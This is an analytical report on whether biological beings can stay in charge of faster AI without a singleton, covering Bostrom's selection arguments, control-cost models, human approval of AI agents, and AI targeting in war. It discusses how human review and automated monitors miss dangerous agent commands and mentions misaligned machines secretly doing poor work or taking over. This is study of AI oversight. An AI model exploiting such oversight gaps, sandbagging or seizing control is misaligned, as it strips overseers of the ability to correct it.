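# Whether biological beings need a singleton or global coordination to stay in charge

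## The claim and what it assumes

A civilization whose machines think faster and better than its biological members has to decide who makes its decisions. It can choose full automation, leaving every decision to the machines, including the choice of the civilization's goals. Or it can keep its biological members in charge, with the machines working for them, and accept the delay this causes.

Two hypothetical civilizations live around neighbouring stars and have equally good artificial intelligence (AI). One is fully automated. Its machines pick a nearby star system to settle, and the ships leave that afternoon. In the other, the machines arrive at the same plan at the same time, but the law requires an assembly of biological members to approve it. The members debate the plan, ask for another study, and vote yes two years later. Their ships arrive to find the system occupied. The slower civilization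 had the same technology and made the same choice, but lost the system because it decided later. If most contests between the two go this way, the automated civilization will come to hold most of the resources within reach, and its neighbour will have to automate too or live on what is left.

A civilization with no neighbour can spend two years on a decision and lose only time, because no rival can overtake it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This report assesses the claim that only a singleton could keep biological beings in charge for long.

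### The post-biological universe

The expectation that biological beings will lose out to machines has a long history in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The historian of astronomy Steven Dick stated it most fully in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), where he proposed that we may live in a postbiological universe, in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He reasoned from the ages of stars that the oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. Technological civilizations might also last a very long time, though our own, the only known example, shows just that they can last a century. Culture changes so much faster than biology that a civilization only thousands of years older than ours would probably have built minds superior to its own.

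Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle to describe the direction in which cultures change. It holds that the main driver of this change is the effort to preserve and extend knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He wrote that any society with the opportunity to increase its intelligence would do so, or fail to do so "at its own peril."

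The peril comes from competitors. Dick's model is *Homo sapiens*, whose larger brain let it outcompete the other hominid species. He expected the same to hold in cultural evolution, where a culture that fails to improve its intelligence may disappear in the presence of rivals such as AI. Without rivals, most of the peril disappears, because a society alone with its resources could decline to build better minds and the main consequence would be slower progress. The argument therefore has least force against a singleton. Dick also describes a peaceful route to the same outcome, in which people willingly have their brains scanned and live on as software, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects. That route doesn't depend on rivalry, and a singleton would not necessarily prevent it.

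Dick tied the stages of this development to the lifetime of a technological civilization, which he counted from its first electronic computers.

| Lifetime | Stage | What it means for SETI, according to Dick |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but near our level; a search for radio or other electromagnetic signals could work |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of machine and biology | Hybrid techniques |
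| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Advanced AI; direct electromagnetic contact is unlikely |

Dick used these stages to estimate that only one civilization in a million is biological at any given time, since he took the biological phase to last about a thousand years and civilizations to last about a billion. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every civilization leaves the biological phase after about a thousand years. If a fraction *f* of civilizations instead stays biological for the whole billion years, the biological share is *f* + (1 − *f*)/1,000,000. This equals Dick's one in a million when *f* is zero, but rises to about one in a hundred, ten thousand times as many, when *f* is one in a hundred. Because his estimate assumes that biological beings do not stay in charge, it can't be used to judge whether they could. Dick acknowledged that the forecast had little support.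 He granted that Moravec, Kurzweil and others may underestimate the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology, though he thought such brakes might lose their effect over time, and he conceded that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that can predict even our own near future.

His census also counts minds by what they are made of, which doesn't show who controls them. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Dick discusses, imagined self-reproducing machines of human-level intelligence colonizing the galaxy under the control of a biological species. Biological beings would be in charge of such a galaxy even if most of its minds were machines.

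The postbiological assumption remains current in SETI. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) treats it as reasonable that any existing extraterrestrial intelligence has already been through the transition. But one can hold the assumption without relying on Dick's competition. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that organic intelligence is probably a brief phase, because the chemical and metabolic limits on the size and power of organic brains do not apply to computers. They add that evolution among machines will not involve natural selection, so machine civilizations need not be aggressive or expansionist and might live quietly for a billion years. If so, a slow biological neighbour would have little to fear. But it is hard to see why selection would stop. Machines that copy themselves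 with small differences, some of which spread faster than others, meet the usual conditions for it, and even a few expansionist machines could take whatever the others left alone.

Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway took a harsher view in their 1966 book *Intelligence in the Universe*. They wrote that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their domination. As Dick quotes them, they saw only one way to prevent it: make the machines "distinctly subnormal in intellectual capacity" and destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. This remedy would be ruinous for a society facing a rival that did not use it. It is an extreme case of what one may call the control cost, the growth or military strength a society gives up by keeping biological beings in its decisions. The scenario of the two neighbouring stars is more favourable to biological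 beings. It assumes that they can have obedient machines as intelligent as anyone's, and that their only disadvantage is the time they take to make decisions.

### What counts as a singleton

In the definition from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a single agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

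Many arrangements could count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes cases in which nobody governs in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an agency, and therefore as a singleton. A moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another might also count. Once enough agents follow such a code and can check each other's compliance, the holdouts may find it in their own interest to join.

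This is why the term is broader than "world government", which for Bostrom is one type of singleton among many. One might object that it is so broad that any successful agreement among independent powers would qualify. The term is also stricter in one respect, because a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if it had rivals within reach, such as independent space colonies or alien civilizations. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact.

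According to Bostrom, all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which agents acting separately produce a result they would all prefer to avoid. Waiting for biological decision-makers can be a problem of this kind. Each of several societies might prefer that all of them wait, but still refuse to wait alone.

### Biological control and tool AI

"In charge" needs a definition too. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that much of the writing on losing control to AI never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A ruler who commands the tide to come in does not control it, because it would have come in anyway. They add that control has levels, so losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher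 one. They also note that one group may be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

Biological control means that biological beings can set a civilization's main goals and overrule its machines. Machines may still run the factories, the supply lines and most of the research. The civilization also doesn't have to be fair or free, because rule by a single biological dictator would meet the definition.

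The standard is demanding because it includes the power to overrule. Chin and colleagues hold that whoever is in control must be able to change goals as well as set them. By contrast, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a study of how competition might prevent humans from choosing the future, Assadi would say that humanity has chosen its future if some group of humans once decided what goals to give its AI systems and the systems kept to them. Under the definition used for biological control, that group's descendants would have lost control if they could no longer change those goals, even if the systems still pursued them faithfully.

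The AI in a biologically controlled civilization is tool AI, meaning that it works for biological decision-makers and does not set the civilization's goals. "Tool AI" usually has a narrower meaning. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, whose example was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws a similar line between specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems and autonomous systems that make decisions on their behalf.

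A self-driving car is an agent under both distinctions, yet it is a tool in the wider sense as long as the passenger picks the destination. The difference affects how much control slows the machines down. Requiring a biological being to approve every action delays each one, but if biological beings choose only the large goals and keep a veto, the machines can run at full speed most of the time. An argument that tool AI is hopelessly slow may therefore be correct about the narrow kind but give little reason to think the same of the wide kind.

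### The four premises

With these terms in place, the claim that only a singleton could afford biological control comes apart into four premises.

1. Biological control is costly.
2. Rivals who avoid the cost displace those who pay it.
3. Nothing short of a singleton stops this displacement.
4. A singleton can stop it.

Recent writing about AI on Earth supports the premises about cost and displacement, at least for companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that firms will replace human managers with AI because doing otherwise "courts immediate economic disadvantage". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) expects people to lose influence as more competitive machine alternatives appear in almost every social function, even if no AI seizes power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver of AI autonomy. These are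 forecasts, and pressure on firms is weaker evidence about the fate of a civilization, because a government can require every firm in its territory to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, and then no domestic competitor gains by leaving the person out. But sovereign states have no higher authority to make such a rule for them, and neither would neighbouring civilizations.

The step from there to a singleton comes from Bostrom, who argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a singleton could control evolution. He feared, however, a future without conscious beings whose welfare mattered, or one in which such beings did nothing but work. He did not consider it a catastrophe for machines to replace biological humans, provided that the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. His argument applies to biological control only if that control is a competitive handicap,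 as he supposed leisure and play might be.

The word "only" makes this a claim that biological control cannot last without a singleton. A singleton would not guarantee biological control, because on Bostrom's definition a superintelligent machine that ignored its biological subjects would also be a singleton. The argument assumes only that a singleton could stop displacement. If even that were false, the right conclusion would be that no civilization can sustain biological control, however it organizes itself. Assadi similarly notes that a world government would make it possible to prevent a future shaped by competition, but would not necessarily prevent one.

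Each premise needs a separate test. Whether biological control puts a side at a disadvantage depends on how many decisions have to wait for a biological being, and for how long. Whether that disadvantage leads to displacement depends on its size, how long the competition lasts, and whether the faster side can use its growth to gain control of its neighbour's resources.

The premise that only a singleton would suffice is the most vulnerable, because one working alternative would refute it. Owners might let AI compete on their behalf and keep the right to decide later how to use the gains. Independent powers might agree to keep biological beings in charge and enforce the agreement on each other. Or defence might be so much easier than attack that a slow society could ignore its faster rivals. Assadi lists world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage as conditions that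 could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure.

The premise that a singleton can keep biological beings in charge holds only if one would last and leave its biological members with the final say. The necessity claim does not depend on how likely a singleton is to form, but the less likely one is, the less hope the claim leaves. Success on one planet would not settle the matter permanently. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that the same challenge returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

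## How much slow decision-makers cost

In the civilization whose assembly took two years to approve a settlement, the machines will carry out millions of further steps before anyone lands. They will order metal, test engines and correct the fleet's course. The assembly could control this work in three ways:

- Approving each action. An official signs every order before the machines carry it out.
- Reviewing samples or exceptions. Inspectors look at, say, one order in a thousand, and at any order that a warning system flags.
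- Setting goals with a power to overrule. The assembly decides which star systems the fleet may settle and what risks it may take. The machines do the rest unless someone tells them to stop.

Any of these can amount to biological control, but none guarantees it. An official who signs everything unread controls very little. The power to overrule machines gives an assembly control only if the machines obey a stop order and the assembly knows enough to give one in time. The machines may therefore have to explain themselves in terms biological beings can follow, and sometimes give up a better plan because nobody could understand it well enough to judge it. The control cost includes that loss as well as the time spent waiting.

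### Pricing the wait

Suppose a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, and that a machine needs the same time for each. A share *f* of the steps waits for a biological being, who takes *k* times as long as a machine. If the fully automated project takes one unit of time, the machine steps now take 1 − *f* and the biological steps take *f*·*k*, so

total time = (1 − *f*) + *f*·*k*.

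If *k* is 1,000, a decision that takes a machine one minute takes the assembly almost 17 hours. If 1% of the steps wait for the assembly, the total is 0.99 + 10 = 10.99, so the project takes about 11 times as long. If only 0.01% wait, the total is 0.9999 + 0.1 = 1.0999, so the project takes about 10% longer.

| Share of steps that wait | Total time if *k* = 1,000 | Total time if *k* = 1,000,000 |
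|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 101 |
| 0.0001% | 1.001 | 2 |

The disadvantage of keeping slow biological beings in charge depends on which decisions they make themselves. An assembly that approves every order is in the top row of the table, while one that only sets goals is somewhere near the bottom. The usual mistake is to assume that biological beings must approve every act to stay in charge.

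*f* can fall as *k* rises, so the right-hand column is less discouraging than it may look, even though machines will probably keep getting faster while their biological owners do not. An assembly that makes ten large decisions a year still makes ten whether its machines take a thousand steps between meetings or a billion. The proportional loss then depends on how much of the year the machines spend waiting. If everything stops for 36 days in 365, the civilization loses about 10% of its working time, however fast its machines are.

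Much of a civilization's work also consists of physical processes that faster thinking can't speed up. If a voyage takes 98 years, two years of debate beforehand make the project about 2% longer. But a civilization that leaves two years later can still lose a race for a particular star system, and small losses can compound over a long competition.

Financial traders have worked with a large *k* for decades. Their software can place an order in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal. No firm could trade this way if people had to approve each order, so they choose the strategies, set limits and keep a way to switch the software off. During the crash of 6 May 2010, a rule written in advance automatically halted trading in an important futures contract at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds, without anyone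 having to react, and prices soon began to recover. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost more than $400 million. Keeping the power to overrule machines has little downside while things go well, but people can use it too late unless they have also decided in advance when the machines must stop automatically.

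### Review that runs alongside the work

The formula applies when the machines stop work until they get an answer. If they can work on other steps in the meantime, slow review requires more labour instead of more time. With *f* at 1% and *k* at 1,000, about ten reviews are in progress at any moment, so ten reviewers working in parallel can keep up. The civilization has to support them, but it avoids an elevenfold delay.

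The machines can also act first and let reviewers check later. A bad decision can then take effect, and the machines can build on it, before anyone finds it. Suppose reviewers reject a share *p* of what they see, and each rejection forces the machines to discard everything they did during the review. The expected waste is then roughly *f*·*p*·*k*, as long as this is well below 1. With the same *f* and *k* and a rejection rate of 3%, it comes to 0.3, or about 30% extra work. This estimate applies only to work that the machines can redo, which excludes irreversible actions such as a missile strike.

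The 3% is a real figure from a modest setting, the AI company Anthropic's own programming agent. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Running ahead of review therefore saves much more time on single actions, where it wastes 3% of the work done in the meantime, than on plans, where it wastes 39%. It makes sense to let machines run ahead on details and make them wait for large decisions, which are also rarer.

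As users gain experience with AI agents, they seem to rely less on manual approval and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The share of steps that users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

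A software company went through a similar change on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. Output per developer roughly doubled in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept the same workload and every pull request had needed their review, the total could have grown by only half.

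The firm relaxed human review instead. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The case is good evidence that approving each action becomes a bottleneck, but much weaker evidence that dropping approval is safe. It also shows people giving up detailed review while keeping control of the goals, since managers set the target and could have changed it.

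A wider study found that much of the gain from AI disappears between writing software and publishing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, but raised releases by only 30%.

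In their explanation, each stage of production combines the output of the stage below with human effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for missing effort. If the lower stage's output grows without limit while human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the weight of the lower stage's output and σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. With their best-fitting values, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, even infinite code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%.

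The gap may have other causes besides slow review. Releases lag behind code, so part of the gain may not have reached them yet. AI tools write wordier code, which inflates line counts, though it should affect commit counts much less. In four app marketplaces, the supply of new apps mostly grew but total use did not, either because the extra apps were poor or because users hadn't found them yet. Much of the human effort is also ordinary work, such as deciding what a program should do and preparing it for release. Machines that could do this work would remove that part of the bottleneck without taking control of anyone's goals. The difference between 180% and 30% therefore can't be used to measure how much biological control slows work down.

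### Targeting in war

Delay should do the most harm in war, where an enemy can use the time. In the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and proposes targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, and adds that human officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike.

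A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers can review targets in parallel. If each review took an hour, 42 officers on duty at all times could get through a thousand a day. They could also check buildings and other fixed targets before the campaign began. So the pace didn't rule out careful review if the military had enough trained people and used them, but it may not have had enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for targeting jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

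On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The target database still listed the building as a military facility. The Decoder writes that an analyst had noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

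Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures investigators identified. Officials quoted in Klare's article blamed human error. These explanations are compatible, since the human error may have been skipping a slow check. The school had stood there for years, so checking it before the war would hardly have delayed the campaign.

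The broad assessment that analysts normally carry out soon after such a strike was also late, and had not begun by early July, according to the television station KEYT. Any after-the-fact review can be delayed like this because a late review, unlike a late approval, doesn't stop the work and prompt complaints. The US military has since moved towards reviewing exceptions. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, describes changes to Maven that let it flag inconsistent intelligence for analysts, while commanders still decide on strikes.

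Fast targeting did not win the war. By July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The war shows that once a side has run out of useful targets, it gains nothing by choosing them faster. But we can't infer from one war against a much weaker opponent what faster decisions would be worth against an equal, and we shouldn't conclude that they'd be worth little.

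### Speed and quality of judgement

So far we have assumed that biological beings make the same decisions as machines, only more slowly. Their decisions may also be better or worse, and that difference can matter more than the delay.

In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For some years this was the standard example of what people could add to a machine, but chess programs later became so strong that a human partner could add little. In military image analysis, people were recently still more accurate than the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the AI system Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts.

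*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, is the best current summary of such comparisons. Results varied widely, but on average people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI by itself. In those, the combination did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

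The same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, traced the loss to tasks where the AI was the stronger partner. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it found that combining humans and AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was. As machines improve, there will be more tasks where people who change the machine's answer tend to make it worse. For those tasks, having a person approve each act makes decisions less accurate as well as slower.

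There are exceptions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock in which human-AI teams earned about 10% more than the better of human or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments. That would favour having biological beings choose the goals and machines choose the means. These experiments also measure performance on a goal the researchers have set, so a machine that does well in them isn't necessarily better than its owners at knowing what the owners want.

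People are particularly bad at checking long series of small actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with its agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but notes that the automated check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. This evidence suggests that requiring a person to approve each action, the form of biological control that slows work the most, is also a poor safeguard.

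### When review pays for itself

A full account of the losses from slow decision-making has to subtract the losses that review prevents. A slow reviewer can be worth having alongside a better machine reviewer if the two make different mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage far more often than human reviewers did, with an overlap of 20.9% against 3.4%. Three similar machine reviewers may therefore be little more useful than one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey on a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, in which 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. A civilization could build machine reviewers that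 differ more from one another, but this would be harder if they all came from the same training process and shared a flaw that nobody had noticed.

Suppose that biological control reduces a civilization's output by a share *c*, that unsupervised machines would make a ruinous mistake with probability *q*, and that reviewers would catch it with probability *d*. Control is worthwhile when *d*·*q* is greater than *c*. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of such mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, giving up 10% of output is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is above 74%. If control reduces output by 0.1%, a chance of 0.74% is enough. Reviewers who looked at a few large decisions with fresh attention would probably catch more, which would lower both thresholds. Biological control could therefore well prevent more loss than it causes when biological beings decide rarely and carefully, but hardly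 ever when they approve everything.

However, not every benefit to the biological beings makes their civilization more competitive. If they stop their machines from starting a war they would lose, the civilization is stronger for it, and that gain reduces the control cost. They might also stop misaligned machines, meaning machines whose goals differ from their owners', from taking over. This could be the most valuable result of review for the owners, but it wouldn't necessarily help their civilization against rivals, because a civilization run by its own misaligned machines might expand and fight just as well. Preventing the takeover would help if the machines had been secretly doing poor work for their owners, or would probably have wrecked the civilization while seizing it.

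## When a small cost leads to displacement

A control cost of a few percent would matter little to a civilization in any one year. It can matter much more over centuries, because rivals that avoid the cost can invest what they save and grow faster for as long as the competition lasts. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argued that such competition could eliminate traits we value if they are inefficient, unless a singleton prevents it. He wanted to weaken confidence that evolution will keep producing good things just because it has so far, rather than to make a forecast.

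### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom's argument starts from mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running it as software. Uploads could copy themselves, and engineers could divide their minds into modules for particular skills. An upload that needs its accounts done might rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill. Later it might rent a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that insisted on doing their own thinking would be less efficient, and those that outsourced it would gradually outcompete them. Bostrom called the uploads that outsourced their thinking "mindless outsourcers". The process could end in a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. He allowed that modules might work well only in combinations much like a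 human mind, but saw no reason to count on this.

In Bostrom's other scenario, agents stay conscious but give up everything they enjoy. Humour, games, art and friendship take time, and the most successful worker of the future may be one that never stops working. Bostrom called agents that keep both their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing.

Bostrom suggested that pastimes such as dancing, joking and poetry may have survived competition because they evolved, like the peacock's tail, as hard-to-fake signals of fitness or status. He doubted that advanced agents would need them, since such agents could hire auditors to inspect each other's qualities, which might use far fewer resources than display.

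People's present habits do not show what selection would favour in the long run, because our desires have not yet adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do, because few care about descendants in the abstract. Given enough time in stable conditions, selection would probably favour people who do care. Uploads could change much faster, since they need no childhood and their population might double within days.

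A society that wanted to protect its eudaemonic members could try to stop more efficient variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random mutations in software. But agents also change as they learn and combine modules, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure if it helped them to multiply. Bostrom concluded that the society would instead have to use measures such as taxes and bans to make sure eudaemonic agents do well in at least part of the economy.

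A single country or colony could do this within its own borders, but selection would then act between countries or colonies. Suppose one colony taxes outsourcing to support its artists, while its neighbour puts everything into growth. The first colony's artists no longer lose to outsourcers, but the colony now loses to its neighbour for the same reason its artists would have lost without the tax. In the long run, the colony becomes marginal, dies out or abandons its policy.

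A government that expects its neighbours to overtake it in a century may cut its protections now, while it is still strong. The result of competitive selection can therefore arrive long before anyone is displaced. A singleton has no external rivals, so it has nobody to fear and selection cannot act at any higher level. This is why Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

Bostrom acknowledged that in a war over resources, the efficient agents might not all be on the same side. Coalitions might compete for members, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of the less efficient eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms and be safe from then on. But a permanent alliance that had defeated all others and enforced its own laws would itself be a kind of singleton, and he thought it better to create one without the war.

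### From worthwhile lives to biological control

Bostrom feared losing conscious and worthwhile lives, so he would have much less reason to want a singleton if the machines that took over were conscious and lived well. The argument also changes in other ways when the inefficient trait is biological control.

Biological control is probably a smaller disadvantage than valuing play. Every agent that values play loses working time every day, but in a biologically governed civilization only the highest decision-makers have to be slow. Its factories and fleets can be full of mindless outsourcers that work as hard as any rival's. But biological control is easier to lose, because a civilization can hand its decisions to the equivalent of an executive module in a single vote, without anyone dying or changing.

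Selection also removes a trait only if the trait is a net disadvantage. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, which shares Bostrom's worry, describes a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put RNA from a virus into a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated this many times. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer needed parts such as the protein coat, which a virus needs outside the dish. Biological control can likewise be an advantage where review prevents more loss than it causes, and selection would then favour the civilizations that keep it.

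Bostrom distinguished two forms of displacement. A group's rivals may take its resources until it dies out, or the group may survive, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of total wealth and population keeps falling. He doubted that a group with a falling share could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he thought the outcome would be a disaster, because its rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

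The distinction matters more for biological control than it did for him. Biological beings who keep a few star systems while machines take the rest of the galaxy are still in charge of their own civilization, though they have lost the chance to govern anything more. A falling share therefore doesn't show that biological control can't last without a singleton. For that control to end, the biological beings would have to die out, or at least lose or give up control of what they have.

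### How quickly a share shrinks

Suppose that the rivals' resources grow at a rate *g*, while the resources of those who pay for biological control grow at *g*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the control cost. After *t* years the rivals have multiplied their resources by e^(*gt*) and the payers by e^(*g*(1 − *c*)*t*). The payers' odds, meaning their resources divided by their rivals', have changed by a factor of

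e^(*g*(1 − *c*)*t*) / e^(*gt*) = e^(−*cgt*).

If the payers start with 99% of all resources and end with 1%, the ratio of their resources to everyone else's falls from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/(*cg*) years, or about 9.19/(*cg*). With a control cost *c* of 10% and growth *g* of 5% a year, it takes about 1,840 years. If machines could raise growth to 100% a year, it would take about 92 years.

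A large head start gives little protection as long as growth continues. Rivals who begin with a millionth of all resources would catch up after about 138 years at the faster rate. This supports Bostrom's view that even a few agents with efficient habits could eventually dominate.

But growth can't continue indefinitely. For the payers to fall from 99% to 1% at a control cost of 10%, the rivals have to multiply their resources by about 10^40, whether that takes 92 years or 1,840. All the stars in the observable universe probably give off less than 10^36 times the power that humanity uses today. A civilization could get more out of each watt, but presumably only up to a limit. Bostrom noted that even expansion at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially (in proportion to a fixed power of time), which in the long run is much slower than exponential growth.

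If the rivals can multiply their resources by at most *G* before growth ends for everyone, e^(*gt*) never exceeds *G*, and the payers' odds end up multiplied by *G*^(−*c*). If *G* is 10^20, for example, growing that much at today's efficiency would require all the light of about five million suns.

| Control cost | Years from 99% to 1% at *g* = 5% | Years from 99% to 1% at *g* = 100% | Factor on the odds if *G* = 10^20 | Final share of payers who start with 50% |
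|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,840 | 92 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 18,400 | 920 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 184,000 | 9,200 | 0.95 | 49% |

When total growth is bounded, the outcome depends on the control cost and how much growth remains, and no longer on the speed of growth. At *G* = 10^20, a cost of about 1.5% halves the odds. An assembly that stops all work for 36 days a year has a cost of about 10% and loses nearly its whole share, while one that adds 0.1% to the time its machines need loses almost nothing. Head starts also matter again. If the rivals start with a millionth of all resources, a group with a control cost of 10% still has about 99.99% when growth ends. Even a group whose share falls from 50% to 1% multiplies its own resources by 10^18.

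Unlike a cost that lowers the growth rate, a one-time cost does not compound. If a society uses 10% of its resources once to set up its institutions of control, its odds fall by 10% and then stay constant, so a share of 99% becomes 98.9%. A single delay also lowers the odds only once, but the reduction can be large when growth is fast. Waiting two years before starting to grow multiplies the odds by e^(−2*g*), which is about 0.90 at 5% growth and 0.14 at 100%. After that, both sides grow at the same rate.

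A society can also make up for a recurring loss of output by consuming less. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, a society that loses 10% of its output but reinvests half of the rest will grow as fast as a rival that loses nothing and reinvests 45%. This helps only against rivals that consume part of their output, and selection among the rivals favours those that consume the least.

The calculation leaves out force. If a faster rival can seize what a slower society already owns, it can keep gaining after growth has stopped, so the bound on growth no longer protects the slower society. The slower society also has reason to worry long before its share falls to 1%. Two powers that start out equal reach a ratio of two to three after about 81 years if growth is 5% a year and the control cost is 10%, and after four years if growth is 100%. At that point, a government that feared conquest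 might well abandon biological control, though one with secure borders would have much less reason to.

### Races for unclaimed territory

Small differences in speed matter more when star systems are unclaimed, because those systems may go to whoever arrives first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out which colonists would end up at the frontier. In his model, colonists land a "seed" at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch more seeds. They choose how long to stay at each oasis, how far and how fast the seeds fly, and how well to protect them from damage in flight.

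He assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, that colonists differ in their values or can change them, and that each colony is free to act on its own. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the expansion has gone on long enough that selection has determined how colonists at the frontier behave.

Let *x* be the distance from one oasis to the next generation's oasis, and *T* the time from one landing to the next. Among colonists who can keep up their numbers, those with the highest *x*/*T* take the frontier. Keeping up their numbers requires an average of at least one seed from each oasis to survive and settle. At the frontier the average is exactly one, because if it were two, some colonists could launch sooner with fewer resources, still keep up their numbers, and pull ahead.

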